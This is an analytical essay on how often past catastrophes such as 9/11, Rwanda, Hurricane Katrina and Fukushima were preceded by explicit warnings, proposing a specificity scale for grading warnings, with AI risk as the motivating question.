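# How often catastrophes were preceded by explicit warnings that went unheeded, and what the record suggests about AI

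## What has to be estimated

After a large disaster, inquiries and journalists often find someone who had foreseen it, such as an engineer who wrote a memo or a scientist who had modelled the flood. In *Warnings* (2017), Richard A. Clarke and R.P. Eddy call such people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. The book is a popular statement of an idea that many people hold more loosely, that catastrophes seldom come without warning and that the people in charge usually ignore the warnings. Its second half applies the idea to present dangers, including artificial intelligence. If AI caused a catastrophe, would it more likely be one that nobody had predicted, or one that people had predicted and not acted on?

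Past catastrophes can help with that question only if the claim about them is clear, and some versions of it are stronger than others. The strongest, paraphrased in a 2017 press report that the blog EU-Digest reposted, is that nearly every catastrophe in the world had been predicted by an expert whom others ignored. In an interview with the website Big Think, Clarke said that the investigation afterwards "almost always revealed" such a person. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, an article for The Penn Gazette, he claimed a "regular pattern", and in the book itself the two men write only of "many instances". "Nearly every" presumably means more than 90%, while "many instances" would be true of thirty disasters in a thousand.

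The evidence in the book cannot support the strong version. Clarke and Eddy tell seven stories: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima meltdowns, mining disasters in West Virginia, the rise of ISIS, Bernie Madoff's fraud and the recession of 2008. Clarke describes them as past events "where we found Cassandras who were right". Disasters without a Cassandra were ineligible, so all seven cases were bound to have one. This is a reasonable way to study what ignored experts have in common, which was the authors' purpose, but it cannot show what proportion of disasters had a Cassandra. An investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor criticized the book in a *Book review* (2018) for praising data-driven experts while being "mostly anecdote-driven" itself.

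Rejecting the claim is no easier. A single unforeseen disaster does not refute "nearly every", and the usual objection, that most prophets of doom are wrong, is about the share of warnings that come true rather than the share of catastrophes that had warnings. The key words also have no fixed meaning. In their account of the September 11 attacks, Clarke and Eddy write that by 1999 Clarke and a number of FBI and CIA officials were warning about al-Qaeda, but that none of them could predict the time, place or method. Military intelligence officers would call this strategic warning (of the intent) without tactical warning (of when, where and how). Whether September 11 counts as a catastrophe with a warning depends on which of the two is meant, and a few such choices could probably move the overall proportion from a minority to nearly all.

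### A threshold for catastrophe

Existing definitions differ by many orders of magnitude. The *Data Structure and Content Description* of EM-DAT, an international disaster database, formally defines a disaster as an "unforeseen and often sudden event", which, read literally, makes a foreseen disaster impossible. In practice, the compilers use EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, in which foresight plays no part. An event qualifies if it causes ten deaths, affects 100 people, or leads to an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance. This bar is so low that EM-DAT lists 2,678 river floods alone, and probably nobody has searched the archives for warnings about most of them. The database also leaves out war, violence and terrorism, which would exclude two of Clarke and Eddy's seven cases and any deliberate attack carried out with the help of AI.

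At the other extreme, Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. It finds 11 since 1500, all of them epidemics, wars or famines. That is too few for a useful proportion, and none was a failure of technology.

California's legislature chose a threshold between these when it passed a law on advanced AI models in September 2025. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The figure of 50 is a convention, and a California State Assembly committee analysis of another version of the bill uses 100. Still, it makes some sense to compare past disasters with a possible AI disaster using a threshold that lawmakers have already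 set for AI.

A catastrophe here is an event or connected chain of events that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, whatever its cause and whether or not anyone foresaw it. The definition includes chains of events so that it covers pandemics and financial crises, which unfold over months. Property includes intangible property, as in the Californian law, so financial losses count. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 killed seven people and qualifies only because the orbiter was worth more than $1 billion.

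Many obscure events still meet this threshold, and nobody can examine them all, so any proportion will come from the well-documented ones. That probably raises the figure, because investigators search hardest for warnings after the most famous disasters.

### Two conditional probabilities

Let C stand for a catastrophe and W for an explicit warning, meaning a statement documented before the event that a named kind of harm may occur. The warned share is the proportion of catastrophes for which such a warning exists, P(W | C). Warning reliability is the proportion of warnings that came true, P(C | W). Clarke and Eddy's claim is about the warned share. People who answer that doomsayers are usually wrong are talking about warning reliability, and both sides can be right at once. Bayes' rule connects the two:

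P(C | W) = P(W | C) × P(C) / P(W)

People tend to leave out P(W), how often warnings are issued at all, when they discuss this subject. If warnings are common and catastrophes are rare, warnings can precede nearly every catastrophe (a warned share close to 1) even though almost none of them are followed by one (a reliability close to 0).

Officials publish both numbers for tornado warnings. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the American definitions. The probability of detection is the share of a tornado's track, measured minute by minute, that was covered by a warning in force at the time, averaged over all the tornadoes in a year. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. The goals are a probability of detection of at least 72% and a false alarm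 ratio of at most 71%, so the second goal is met even if tornadoes follow only 29% of warnings.

If the Weather Service exactly met its detection and false-alarm goals in a year with 1,400 tornadoes, which is about the average, and each tornado was either missed or covered by a single warning, forecasters would catch about 1,000 tornadoes. They would issue roughly 3,500 warnings, about 2,500 of them false alarms. In practice, Bewley and colleagues report that the service met its false-alarm goal in nine of the last twelve years and consistently missed its detection goal.

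Forecasters can also warn of a larger share of events by accepting more false alarms. NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, reported for fiscal year 2005 that with the technology of the time, a higher rate of accuracy meant more false alarms. Emergency managers and media in its surveys called this "tolerable" if it came with longer lead times and better accuracy. A high share of events preceded by warnings can therefore simply reflect a willingness to warn often.

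The same thing can happen without any skill if enough people make predictions. In a comment to Clarke, a reader of The Penn Gazette said he could start a blog for every major city, forecast an extreme downturn in each, and be right in a few of them. Suppose 300 people issue warnings at random, each with a 1% chance of predicting any given disaster. The chance that at least one of them predicts it is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Nearly every disaster would have been predicted by someone, but none of these people would be worth listening to. Real experts do not guess at random, but we cannot tell from the warned share alone whether the experts were perceptive or there were simply many guessers.

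Bayesian Investor describes something close to the second world in finance. The book's hero of 2008 correctly foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup, but thousands of similarly competent people warn that something is wrong with one company or another. The reviewer, who invests for a living, ignores most of them because their good warnings look so much like their bad ones. Clarke and Eddy concede much of this. They write that most predictions of doom are ignored because they deserve to be, and their template for judging a warner is an attempt to identify the rest.

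The two quantities inform different decisions. The warned share helps show where prevention fails. If it is high, paying people to discover new dangers achieves rather little, and the money should go into getting institutions to act on what somebody already knows. A low share strengthens the case for research into unknown hazards and for defences that work against many kinds of harm. Garber (2017), in a review also titled *Warnings*, asks how much a government should invest in identifying threats and how much in responding to them, a question that seems hard to answer without at least a rough idea of the warned share.

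Whether to act on a particular warning depends on its reliability, P(C | W). If a precaution costs K and would fully prevent a loss of L, it pays for itself when P(C | W) is greater than K / L. A $10 million precaution against a $1 billion loss is worth taking at any reliability above 1%. By the same reasoning, a family can sensibly go down to the cellar for a tornado warning that is probably a false alarm. The warned share does not appear in this rule. Someone who learns that 90% of catastrophes had warnings still knows very little about today's warning until they also know how often similar warnings turn out to be false alarms.

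We need both numbers to judge some proposals. In The Penn Gazette, Clarke argues for a National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President. Even if a high warned share meant there were warnings for such an office to find, its staff would spend most of their time on catastrophes that were never going to happen if reliability were low.

### Four classes of outcome

"Warned" and "not warned" are too coarse for the question about AI, because a warning can fail people in several ways. Catastrophes fall into four classes:

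1. Unpredicted. No explicit warning of this kind of harm existed.
2. Predicted in general but surprising in mechanism. People had warned of the kind of harm, but it came about by a cause or path that nobody had described.
3. Predicted specifically and unheeded. Someone had described the path, and those able to act did nothing, or did plainly less than the warning called for.
4. Predicted and acted on, but not enough. The response was roughly what the warning called for, and the catastrophe happened anyway.

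A warning that prompts only a token response counts as unheeded, as it does for Clarke and Eddy. Otherwise, any warning that led to a committee meeting would count as heeded. The last class is for cases like a tornado that kills sixty people in a town where the sirens sounded in time and residents took shelter.

Surprise in mechanism is the hardest to apply, since every event is new if described in enough detail. A workable test is whether the measures the warning called for would have met the danger. If so, the missing detail did not matter much. September 11 is difficult to classify even with this test. None of the officials Clarke names foresaw the method, which suggests a surprise in mechanism, but vigorous action against al-Qaeda might have broken up the plot whatever its method. Clarke and Eddy write that officials in the Bush administration, like those in the book's other failures,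 heard the warnings, did not fully believe them, and did not act.

The result depends heavily on how the classes are grouped. Suppose there were twenty catastrophes: three that nobody predicted, seven that had explicit warnings but happened through a surprising mechanism, eight that were predicted specifically and unheeded, and two that happened despite a proportionate response. Counting every explicit warning, 17 of the 20, or 85%, were warned of. Counting only those whose path someone had described gives 50%. Counting only those that an expert predicted in detail and others ignored, which is closest to what Clarke and Eddy have in mind, gives 40%. Someone could report any of these figures as the share of catastrophes that "had a warning".

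All four classes contain only disasters that happened, so they omit the warnings that worked. Bayesian Investor gives an example from the book's Fukushima chapter, in which the people responsible for another Japanese nuclear site believed a warning about tsunamis and protected the site adequately. Laurie Garrett, a journalist who has covered epidemics for decades, is the Cassandra of the book's pandemic chapter. Big Think quotes her as saying that "You never get credit for correctly predicting an outbreak", because once countermeasures succeed, critics decide the warner exaggerated the threat. Someone who studies only catastrophes will therefore think people ignore warnings more often than they do.

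### Reference class, prior and hindsight bias

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency for a new case. The choice of set can affect the forecast more than any later step. In Steinhardt's data, catastrophes that kill 1% of humanity occur at a rate of about 2% a year, and raising the threshold to 10% lowers the rate to about 0.2%.

A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at evidence about the particular case, and it often comes from a reference class. Steinhardt uses history alone to estimate a 5% chance of a catastrophe of the larger size within 25 years, then adds ten percentage points for AI based on arguments about AI itself. His prior is about whether a catastrophe will happen, while the one needed here is about which class a catastrophe would fall into if it happened.

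Hindsight bias, which psychologists have measured in experiments, is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. A memo's date can show that a warning came before a catastrophe, but the warning can seem clearer to someone who knows what happened next. Eddy called COVID-19 "the most foreseeable catastrophe I can think of" in a Big Think interview after the pandemic had begun, but he and Clarke had already published a chapter on pandemic risk in 2017.

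Hindsight is also why we should define an explicit warning, and a scale for how specific it was, before opening any of the files. The next step is to grade the warnings before well-documented catastrophes, and then to search for catastrophes that had none, since otherwise the sample would have the same selection bias as *Warnings*. We can then use collections of disasters that other people compiled to estimate roughly what proportion had warnings, and correct that estimate for hindsight, averted disasters and false alarms. The last steps are to examine why people failed to act and to apply the findings to AI.

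## Deciding what counts as an explicit warning

A grader should ask the same questions about every disaster, in the same order. The first is whether a record from before the event shows that somebody made the statement, because this is the easiest to settle. In August 2001, an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis, arguing with headquarters about a suspicious flight student named Zacarias Moussaoui, said he wanted to stop somebody from flying a hijacked plane into the World Trade Center. The remark appears in *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. The warning named both the method and the target, but he gave it in a conversation, so it does not count unless somebody wrote it down before 11 September.

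A warning must also state that harm may occur. Meyer and Otto (2016) argue in *How to warn* for distinguishing warnings from signs and indications. For example, an unusual number of terrorism suspects in flight schools is a sign, which becomes a warning when someone writes down what they might do.

The next questions are about detail. Did the author name the kind of harm, the place or system, the mechanism and the size? The answers give a specificity score:

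- **0:** nobody named this kind of harm.
- **1:** someone named the kind of event ("terrorists may attack Americans").
- **2:** someone also named the place, system or actor ("bin Laden's followers may attack inside the United States").
- **3:** someone also named the mechanism and the rough size ("they may fly airliners into office towers and kill thousands").

A document with the right mechanism but no hint of the size stays at 2.

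The grader should record any likelihood or date but give no points for either. People who foresee a disaster can seldom say when it will come, so a scale that required a date would give most of them a zero. These details are needed later to count false alarms, because someone who writes that an attack "may" happen, with no probability or deadline, can never turn out to be wrong. A stated likelihood can also cancel a warning. Before the September 11 attacks, the Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines a CD-ROM that mentioned suicide hijackings but added that "fortunately, we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". The CD-ROM identified the right method of attack, but it was a reassurance because an airline that believed it would have done nothing.

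The last test is whether the warning was actionable. The warner must have named a measure that had a fair chance of preventing the harm or making it much smaller, and the warning must have reached someone able to take that measure in time. Judging that chance means guessing what would have happened if the measure had been taken. This is probably the weakest part of the grading, so it makes sense to start from the view of an official inquiry where one has given it.

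### How researchers define a warning

This report uses its own scale and its own test of whether a warning was actionable, and published definitions differ from them in ways that would change the count. In *(Re)defining Warning*, Proctor (2023) reviewed decades of usage in American intelligence and found three recurring themes: a warning is a communication, it arrives in time, and it persuades. Cynthia Grabo, an early scholar of the subject whom Proctor quotes, held that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker. John Bird, a former intelligence officer responsible for warning, said that a warning that comes too late is not a warning.

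Someone who runs a warning office has good reason to want warnings that reach the right people in time and persuade them, but requiring all of this would ruin a count of unheeded warnings. If a warning had to persuade, a memo that officials read and dismissed would not count, and almost no warning could go unheeded. The count should therefore use delivery and timing to judge whether a warning was actionable, not whether one was given, and leave persuasion out of both tests.

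Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, come closer to a definition that can be used for counting. In their account, a warning mixes claims about knowledge, relevance and action, which are roughly what is going to happen, why the recipient should care, and what to do about it. The specificity score grades the knowledge claim, and the actionable test checks for the action claim. Neither covers relevance. That is a loss, since an official can understand a forecast and not see why it is his problem, but a grader working decades later can rarely reconstruct what a particular reader cared about.

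Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and instead grades them by degree on the quality of the analysis, whether the warning reached the right people, and how receptive those people were. Her framework draws on a long literature, including Roberta Wohlstetter on signals lost in noise and Richard Betts on leaders who hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie use a simpler scheme in a casebook reviewed by Proctor (2025) in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect the threat or fails to communicate it, and in a Type B failure, policymakers do not act on the warning. Type A therefore includes both dangers nobody noticed and dangers an analyst described in a memo that never left the service, which have to be counted separately to estimate the share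 of catastrophes that were preceded by warnings.

Clarke and Eddy's template is instead meant for judging whether a live warning is reliable, or telling "who's right and who's Chicken Little". Its four headings are the warner, the decision maker, the issue and the critics. As Clarke explains in a Big Think video, a promising warner is a recognized expert who works from data and has typically never predicted a disaster before. The decision maker may lack the training to follow the argument, or have an agenda that the warning would disrupt. People resist an issue if it is complex or has never happened before. Critics may dispute the warner's data or dismiss the idea altogether. Many of these criteria also describe why people ignore warnings, so a sample chosen with the template would over-represent ignored ones.

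Bernie Madoff's fraud is easier to grade on the specificity scale than with the template. Bayesian Investor applied the template and gave the warner a high score, the decision makers a moderate one, and the warning itself and the critics low ones, concluding that Madoff would have received fairly low priority. Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst, went to the Securities and Exchange Commission six times to show that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. He named the actor and the mechanism, which scores at least a 2 on the specificity scale, and he told a regulator that could investigate. A grader can establish this without judging Markopolos's personality or his critics.

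### Two documents from the summer of 2001

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters, and to two agents on terrorism squads in New York, about the "possibility of a coordinated effort by Usama Bin Ladin" to send students to American civil aviation schools. He had noticed that many people of interest to investigators were attending such schools in Arizona. He recommended that the FBI list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies, and seek authority to obtain applicants' visa information.

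The memo meets the date requirement, but it is less clear that it specifies the harm. In the Commission's account, the agent described who was learning to fly and not what they might do. Still, a memo to terrorism squads about bin Laden's followers in flight schools is fairly obviously about attacks on aviation, and on that reading it scores 2. A grader who requires the harm to be written down would call it a sign and give it 0. It cannot score 3 on any reading, because the agent told investigators that he was worried about a bomb on board, as on Pan Am Flight 103, and had not meant to warn about suicide pilots.

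The memo fails the actionable test because no manager at FBI headquarters saw it before the attacks, though it was addressed to the managers of two relevant units there. The New York office received it but took no action. Its recommendations may not have been good enough either. The 9/11 Commission does not believe that acting on them promptly would have uncovered the plot, although it thinks the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously a month later.

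The President's Daily Brief, a collection of short articles that CIA staff prepared for the president, included an item on 6 August called "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The analysts named the kind of harm, the actor and the country, so the item scores 2. They gave no date, probability or size. On mechanism, they mentioned an uncorroborated report from 1998 that bin Laden wanted to hijack an aircraft to free prisoners, patterns of activity consistent with "hijackings or other types of attacks", and a telephone call about explosives. President Bush told the Commission that the article was historical, while two of the analysts involved had seen it as a chance to convey that the threat was current and serious. Bush received it five weeks before the attacks and had the authority to act, but the analysts proposed no measure.

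Under a loose test, a warning counts as explicit if someone wrote beforehand only that something like the catastrophe might happen. A strict test requires that the warning gave the method, the target, a rough date and a measure that would have worked, and that it reached someone who could order that measure.

| | Loose test | Specificity | Actionable | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix memo | Warning | 2 (or 0) | No, managers never saw it | No warning |
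| Brief of 6 August | Warning | 2 | No, it had no measure | No warning |

War on the Rocks' *‘Bin Ladin Determined To Strike’* (2021) introduces the brief with the familiar, loose verdict that the intelligence community warned, 36 days before the attacks, that bin Laden intended to attack the United States. This is accurate, but readers can easily take it to mean more than the analysts wrote. Someone who knows the outcome can find "hijack", "New York", "Washington" and "World Trade Center" in the text, but the brief mentions the World Trade Center only when describing the man who bombed it in 1993, and the hijackers in the 1998 report wanted hostages to trade.

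### How the cut-off decides the answer

Under the loose test, almost any attack in 2001 would count as having been preceded by a warning. That spring, officials heard of possible plots in London, Boston, New York, Yemen, Italy and Israel, among other places. If al-Qaeda had bombed Boston, an inquiry would have found the informant who walked into the FBI in early May and named the city. In March, Clarke had warned the national security adviser that terrorists might set off a truck bomb on Pennsylvania Avenue and destroy the West Wing. His warning scores a 3 because he named the mechanism, the place and the size, but the attack never happened.

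A toy calculation shows how quickly the result moves. Suppose that before every disaster there are 1,000 documents that mention the right kind of harm, that their authors are guessing about everything else, and that each further detail (the place, say, or the date) has a one in ten chance of being correct. If the grader demands n correct details, the chance that at least one document qualifies is

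1 − (1 − 0.1ⁿ)^1000

With two details, the warned share is still above 99.9%. It drops to 63% with three and just under 10% with four, even though the authors' foresight hasn't changed. Real authors know something and real details come in clusters, so the true share presumably falls more gradually. But a sufficiently lenient grader will still find a warning for every disaster, and a sufficiently strict one can keep requiring more details until no document passes.

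Any single cut-off is therefore somewhat arbitrary. Håvard Hegre, a political scientist, makes a similar complaint about forecasts of war in an essay for Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues (2022), *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention*. In 2020, a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year would have included the fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray province but excluded Mali and Burkina Faso, while a threshold of 500 would have included all three. He would rather forecast the number of deaths, since anyone can apply a threshold afterwards. For the same reason, it is better to record each disaster's score than a yes or no. The warned share then becomes four numbers: the share of disasters scoring at least 1, at least 2, and 3, and the share with an actionable warning.

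### Disputed cases and warnings of unequal quality

Most famous disasters have many documents behind them, usually of uneven quality. Each case takes the score of its best single document, so several vague memos do not count as a precise one. A grader should not combine the mechanism from one file, the date from another and the recipient from a third, because nobody at the time had all three.

Other warnings before September 11 are better candidates than the two famous documents. According to *Foresight — and Hindsight*, another chapter of the Commission's report, the intelligence community heard in August 1998 that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. This warning had the right target and method but the wrong culprits. It scores 2, or 3 if the grader counts the choice of target as indicating the size of the disaster. Responding to it with stronger cockpit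 doors might have helped, even though watching Libyans would not have.

The paperwork on Moussaoui comes closest to being actionable. On 24 August 2001 the CIA cabled London and Paris about him as a possible "suicide hijacker", and FBI agents in Minneapolis had been pressing their headquarters to seek a warrant to search his laptop. The agents were requesting a specific step, weeks before the attacks, from people who could take it. Headquarters thought the evidence fell short of the legal standard. The 9/11 Commission says only that a maximum effort on Moussaoui "conceivably could have unearthed" his link to the plotters, and that publicity about his arrest might have derailed the plot.

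When careful readers could disagree like this, the grader should record a low and a high score and include both in the count. September 11 scores a 2 or a 3, depending on whether it passes the actionable test. It is classed as a surprise in mechanism on a cautious reading and as an unheeded warning on a generous one.

For the 1994 Rwandan genocide, the dispute is over whether the documents contain warnings at all. Good Authority's *What did the Clinton administration know about Rwanda* (2015) states a common view, that there were ample warnings of violence but too little political will to act. Meyer and his co-authors contest this in another chapter of their book, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019). They checked the sources that other scholars cite and found that most contained no warning and were more ambiguous than those scholars claimed. They suggest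 that hindsight bias partly explains the discrepancy.

Both sides could be right, because a catastrophe counts as warned if even one good document preceded it. In September 1992 an analyst at the US State Department predicted that Hutu extremists might be tempted to play the "genocide card", according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. This prediction names the harm, the place and the actor, so it scores 2. The encyclopedia article *Early Warning* describes a stronger candidate, a cable sent to UN headquarters on 11 January 1994 by Roméo Dallaire, commander of the UN force in Rwanda, reporting a plan to exterminate the Tutsi. He also asked for permission to seize a cache of machetes, and headquarters refused. If the cable was as clear as this summary, Rwanda had an actionable warning with a score of at least 2, however weak the other sources are. But Meyer and his co-authors distrust summaries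 written after a genocide, so the score is provisional until a grader has read the cable.

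## Grading the warnings before Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima tsunami

Hurricanes had flooded New Orleans several times before 2005, and large tsunamis had struck the north-east coast of Japan long before 2011. When a hazard recurs in the same place, people know roughly where it will strike next, so it should be easier to warn of than a terrorist attack. We would need a count to know whether this holds for volcanoes and earthquakes in general. Clarke uses both disasters as examples of ignored experts. In The Penn Gazette he names Ivor van Heerden, a hurricane researcher at Louisiana State University who concluded that the New Orleans levees were nowhere near adequate for a storm like Katrina, and he mentions a "quiet Japanese seismologist" who warned about the Fukushima nuclear plant.

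Detailed written warnings preceded both disasters, but neither flood quite matched the one described. The grades depend on how much that difference matters.

### The warnings in New Orleans

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level inside a ring of levees, with Lake Pontchartrain along its northern edge. In June 2002 the city's newspaper, The Times-Picayune, published its series "Washing Away", which opened with McQuaid and Schleifstein's *In Harm's Way* (2002). The article said that a powerful hurricane could push water over the levees, which would then trap it in the city for days or weeks. It cited an American Red Cross estimate that 25,000 to 100,000 people would die. About 100,000 residents had no transport of their own. A full evacuation needed 72 to 84 hours, but forecasters could not accurately predict where a hurricane would make landfall more than 24 hours ahead.

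The newspaper also printed odds, which few disaster warnings include. The Army Corps of Engineers, which designed the levees, rated those along the lake for a flood that comes once in 300 years on average, and those on the eastern side for one that comes once in 200. Lee Butler, a former Corps engineer whom the newspaper hired, thought the eastern levees would hold back only a 100-year flood. Corps engineers disputed his computer model but admitted that they had calculated their own figures with slide rules in the early 1960s. Over 30 years, the chance of a flood too big for the eastern levees was about 14% by the Corps's rating and about 26% by Butler's.

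The remedies under discussion were higher levees, a $14 billion programme to rebuild marshes and barrier islands, and a wall across the middle of the city that people could shelter behind. Mark Fischetti had made a similar case in Scientific American in 2001, as Democracy Now! noted after the storm. Schleifstein has since recalled that when he proposed the series, one editor dismissed it as more of his "disaster porn".

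The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was already planning for a flooded New Orleans when the series came out. In July 2004, about 300 officials spent eight days in Baton Rouge working through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. FEMA announced in a press release, *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), that the storm's surge had "topped levees in the New Orleans area". Madhu Beriwal, whose company designed the exercise, compared its projections with Katrina's effects in testimony to the Senate (*Preparing for a Catastrophe*, 2006), though some of her figures for Katrina were still provisional.

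| | Pam, as projected | Katrina, as known in January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Water in the city | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in places |
| How it got in | Over the levees | Through breached levees |
| Buildings | 233,986 collapsed | 250,000 homes destroyed |
| In public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| Evacuated before landfall | 36% | 80 to 90% |
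| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | About 1,100, with over 3,000 missing |

The exercise scenario counts as an explicit warning, though it is not quite a forecast. Most of its numbers were very close to the actual figures.

Pam's death toll of 61,290 was far higher than Katrina's. Pam's planners assumed that 36% of 1.9 million people would leave and that 5% of the roughly 1.2 million who stayed would die. Walter Maestri, the emergency director of neighbouring Jefferson Parish, had similarly told McQuaid and Schleifstein that 5 to 10% of those who stayed would die. In fact, 80 to 90% of people left before Katrina. At a 5% death rate, that would still have meant roughly 10,000 to 19,000 deaths, but later counts for all the affected states came to fewer than 2,000. The evacuation therefore explains a good part of the difference, but the planners also seem to have overestimated how deadly the flood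 would be for people who stayed, by something like a factor of ten. They may not have been trying to forecast the toll, since Beriwal says her team chose assumptions that would stress the emergency system.

Officials acted on Pam, but slowly. They held three more workshops, the last ending on 24 August 2005, five days before Katrina struck. By then nobody had worked on command, communications or security. The planners had also largely left out evacuation before the storm, and U.S. senators asked why in *Senate Hearing 109-403*. Accounts conflict on how much the unfinished plan helped. Beriwal repeats a federal official's guess that responders used almost 75% of it to some degree, whereas CBS News reported that nobody put it into effect. Beriwal's company wrote the plan, so the figure she repeats is probably generous.

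The warning reached people with the power to act, though perhaps not the most powerful ones. Michael Brown, who ran FEMA at the time, said in the Sun Journal (2005) that he had followed the planning from the beginning but was "almost sure it didn't go to the White House".

The last warning came on the morning of 28 August, the day before landfall, when the National Weather Service office near New Orleans warned in a bulletin that most of the area would be "uninhabitable for weeks", with roofs and walls failing, long power cuts and a shortage of water. The prediction of weeks was correct, but nearly all the damage described in the bulletin was wind damage. The bulletin also gave less than a day's notice, and the city needed at least three days to evacuate. The city ordered its first mandatory evacuation that day, and Beriwal credits state officials and the National Hurricane Center with urging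 it.

### Over the levees or through them

After the storm President Bush said, "I don't think anybody anticipated the breach of the levees." Fox News quoted the remark in a report on government documents that had predicted severe damage. The report also gave his later explanation that he had meant the false relief people felt when the storm passed and the levees seemed to have held. Read literally, the original remark is closer to the truth than it sounds, though many people took it as plainly untrue. McQuaid and Schleifstein and the designers of Hurricane Pam had all written about water coming over the levees, but they assumed the levees themselves would stand.

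Concrete floodwalls line the drainage canals that run from New Orleans into Lake Pontchartrain, and several failed during Katrina. One of the worst failures was on the 17th Street Canal. *New Orleans' delicate balance came apart in storm*, a 2005 New York Times report, describes how people living nearby had seen only minor flooding before the water in their yards suddenly rose. An Army Corps task force and an independent team led from the University of California, Berkeley, both concluded that walls on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals gave way before the water reached the height they were supposed to hold. On the 17th Street Canal, the pressure pushed the wall outward and opened a gap between the soil and the steel sheets under the wall. Water filled the gap, and the wall slid away on weak clay along with the earth behind it.

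The warnings were much more accurate for the eastern side of the city. The surge did go over the levees there, washed long stretches of them away and flooded the districts where Butler had said the risk was double the official figure. For the lakefront, his results had tended to confirm the Corps' estimate of the protection. He had calculated how high the water might rise, and he could not tell from that whether a wall would fall over before the water reached its top.

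Water stops flowing over an intact levee once the surge drops, but it keeps flowing through a breach until the water in the city is level with the lake. This difference also affects which remedies would have worked. Raising the canal walls on the same clay would have achieved little, and might have made things worse by letting more water build up against them. New marshes and barrier islands could have lowered the surge, but not by 2005. Evacuation would have saved people whichever way the water came in, and three years earlier the newspaper had identified the 100,000 residents who could not leave without help.

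The Berkeley-led team pointed to a 1985 field test as earlier evidence that the walls could fail. Corps engineers had built a full-scale wall on soft ground in the Atchafalaya Basin, west of New Orleans, and raised the water against it. The same kind of gap opened, but the Corps drew a reassuring lesson from the test and used it to justify driving the steel sheets less deeply in New Orleans. In Meyer and Otto's terms the test result was a sign, and it scores 0 unless one of the engineers wrote that the city's floodwalls might fail in this way. That seems harsh, since the test was better evidence than anything in "Washing Away", but the engineers misread the result, which is a different failure from ignoring a written warning.

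Van Heerden's warning is harder to grade. According to Clarke, he modelled storm surges and judged the levee system inadequate. He therefore identified the place and the kind of harm, so his warning scores at least 2. Whether it scores higher depends on if he expected the walls to break or only to be too low, which is unclear from Clarke's summary.

### What TEPCO knew about tsunamis

Reactors 1 to 4 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, with their emergency power systems inside the main buildings. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022) carefully sets out what the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had been told about tsunamis and when.

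Japanese engineers normally based their tsunami planning on past events. Under a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in February 2002, they took the historical tsunami that had affected a site most, varied the details of the earthquake behind it, and designed for the worst result. In July 2002 a government earthquake committee published a long-term assessment that looked beyond the record of each stretch of coast. The committee concluded that an earthquake like the one behind the Meiji Sanriku tsunami of 1896 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench from Sanriku in the north to Boso in the south, including the sea off Fukushima. It put the probability for the whole trench at about 20% within 30 years and 30% within 50, so the chance for the stretch facing the plant was smaller. It expected a tsunami magnitude (a scale that rates earthquakes by the waves they produce)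 of around 8.2.

Four years later the nuclear regulator told companies to reassess their plants. TEPCO had an affiliated company calculate the tsunami that the 1896 earthquake would have caused if it had happened off Fukushima. The company reported back around April 2008. In its model, the tsunami peaked at 15.707 metres at the south-east edge of the site and left about 2.6 metres of water beside reactor building 4.

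TEPCO began to look at countermeasures, then stopped. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), Sakae Muto, deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided in July 2008 to ask the civil engineers' society to study the matter first. The company took no immediate measures. Doing nothing else for more than two and a half years is harder to defend than asking for a second opinion on a startling number. Even Justice Kanno Hiroyuki, who sided with the government when the case reached the Supreme Court, thought both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow".

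Geologists studying the Jogan tsunami of 869 had found its sand several kilometres inland on the plain around Sendai, north of the plant, above layers from earlier tsunamis. A team led by Koji Minoura reported in 2001 that waves of this size seemed to return roughly every thousand years, and more than a thousand had passed. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, the seismologist in Clarke and Eddy's chapter, who worked at a national research institute, asked a government panel reviewing the plant why TEPCO had left the Jogan earthquake out. By then TEPCO had tried a model of that earthquake and got a wave of about 9 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. This result complicates the story of an ignored warning. Okamura was right that the region could produce a giant tsunami, but a company that accepted the Jogan model at face value would have concluded that the wave would stop about a metre below the reactor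 buildings.

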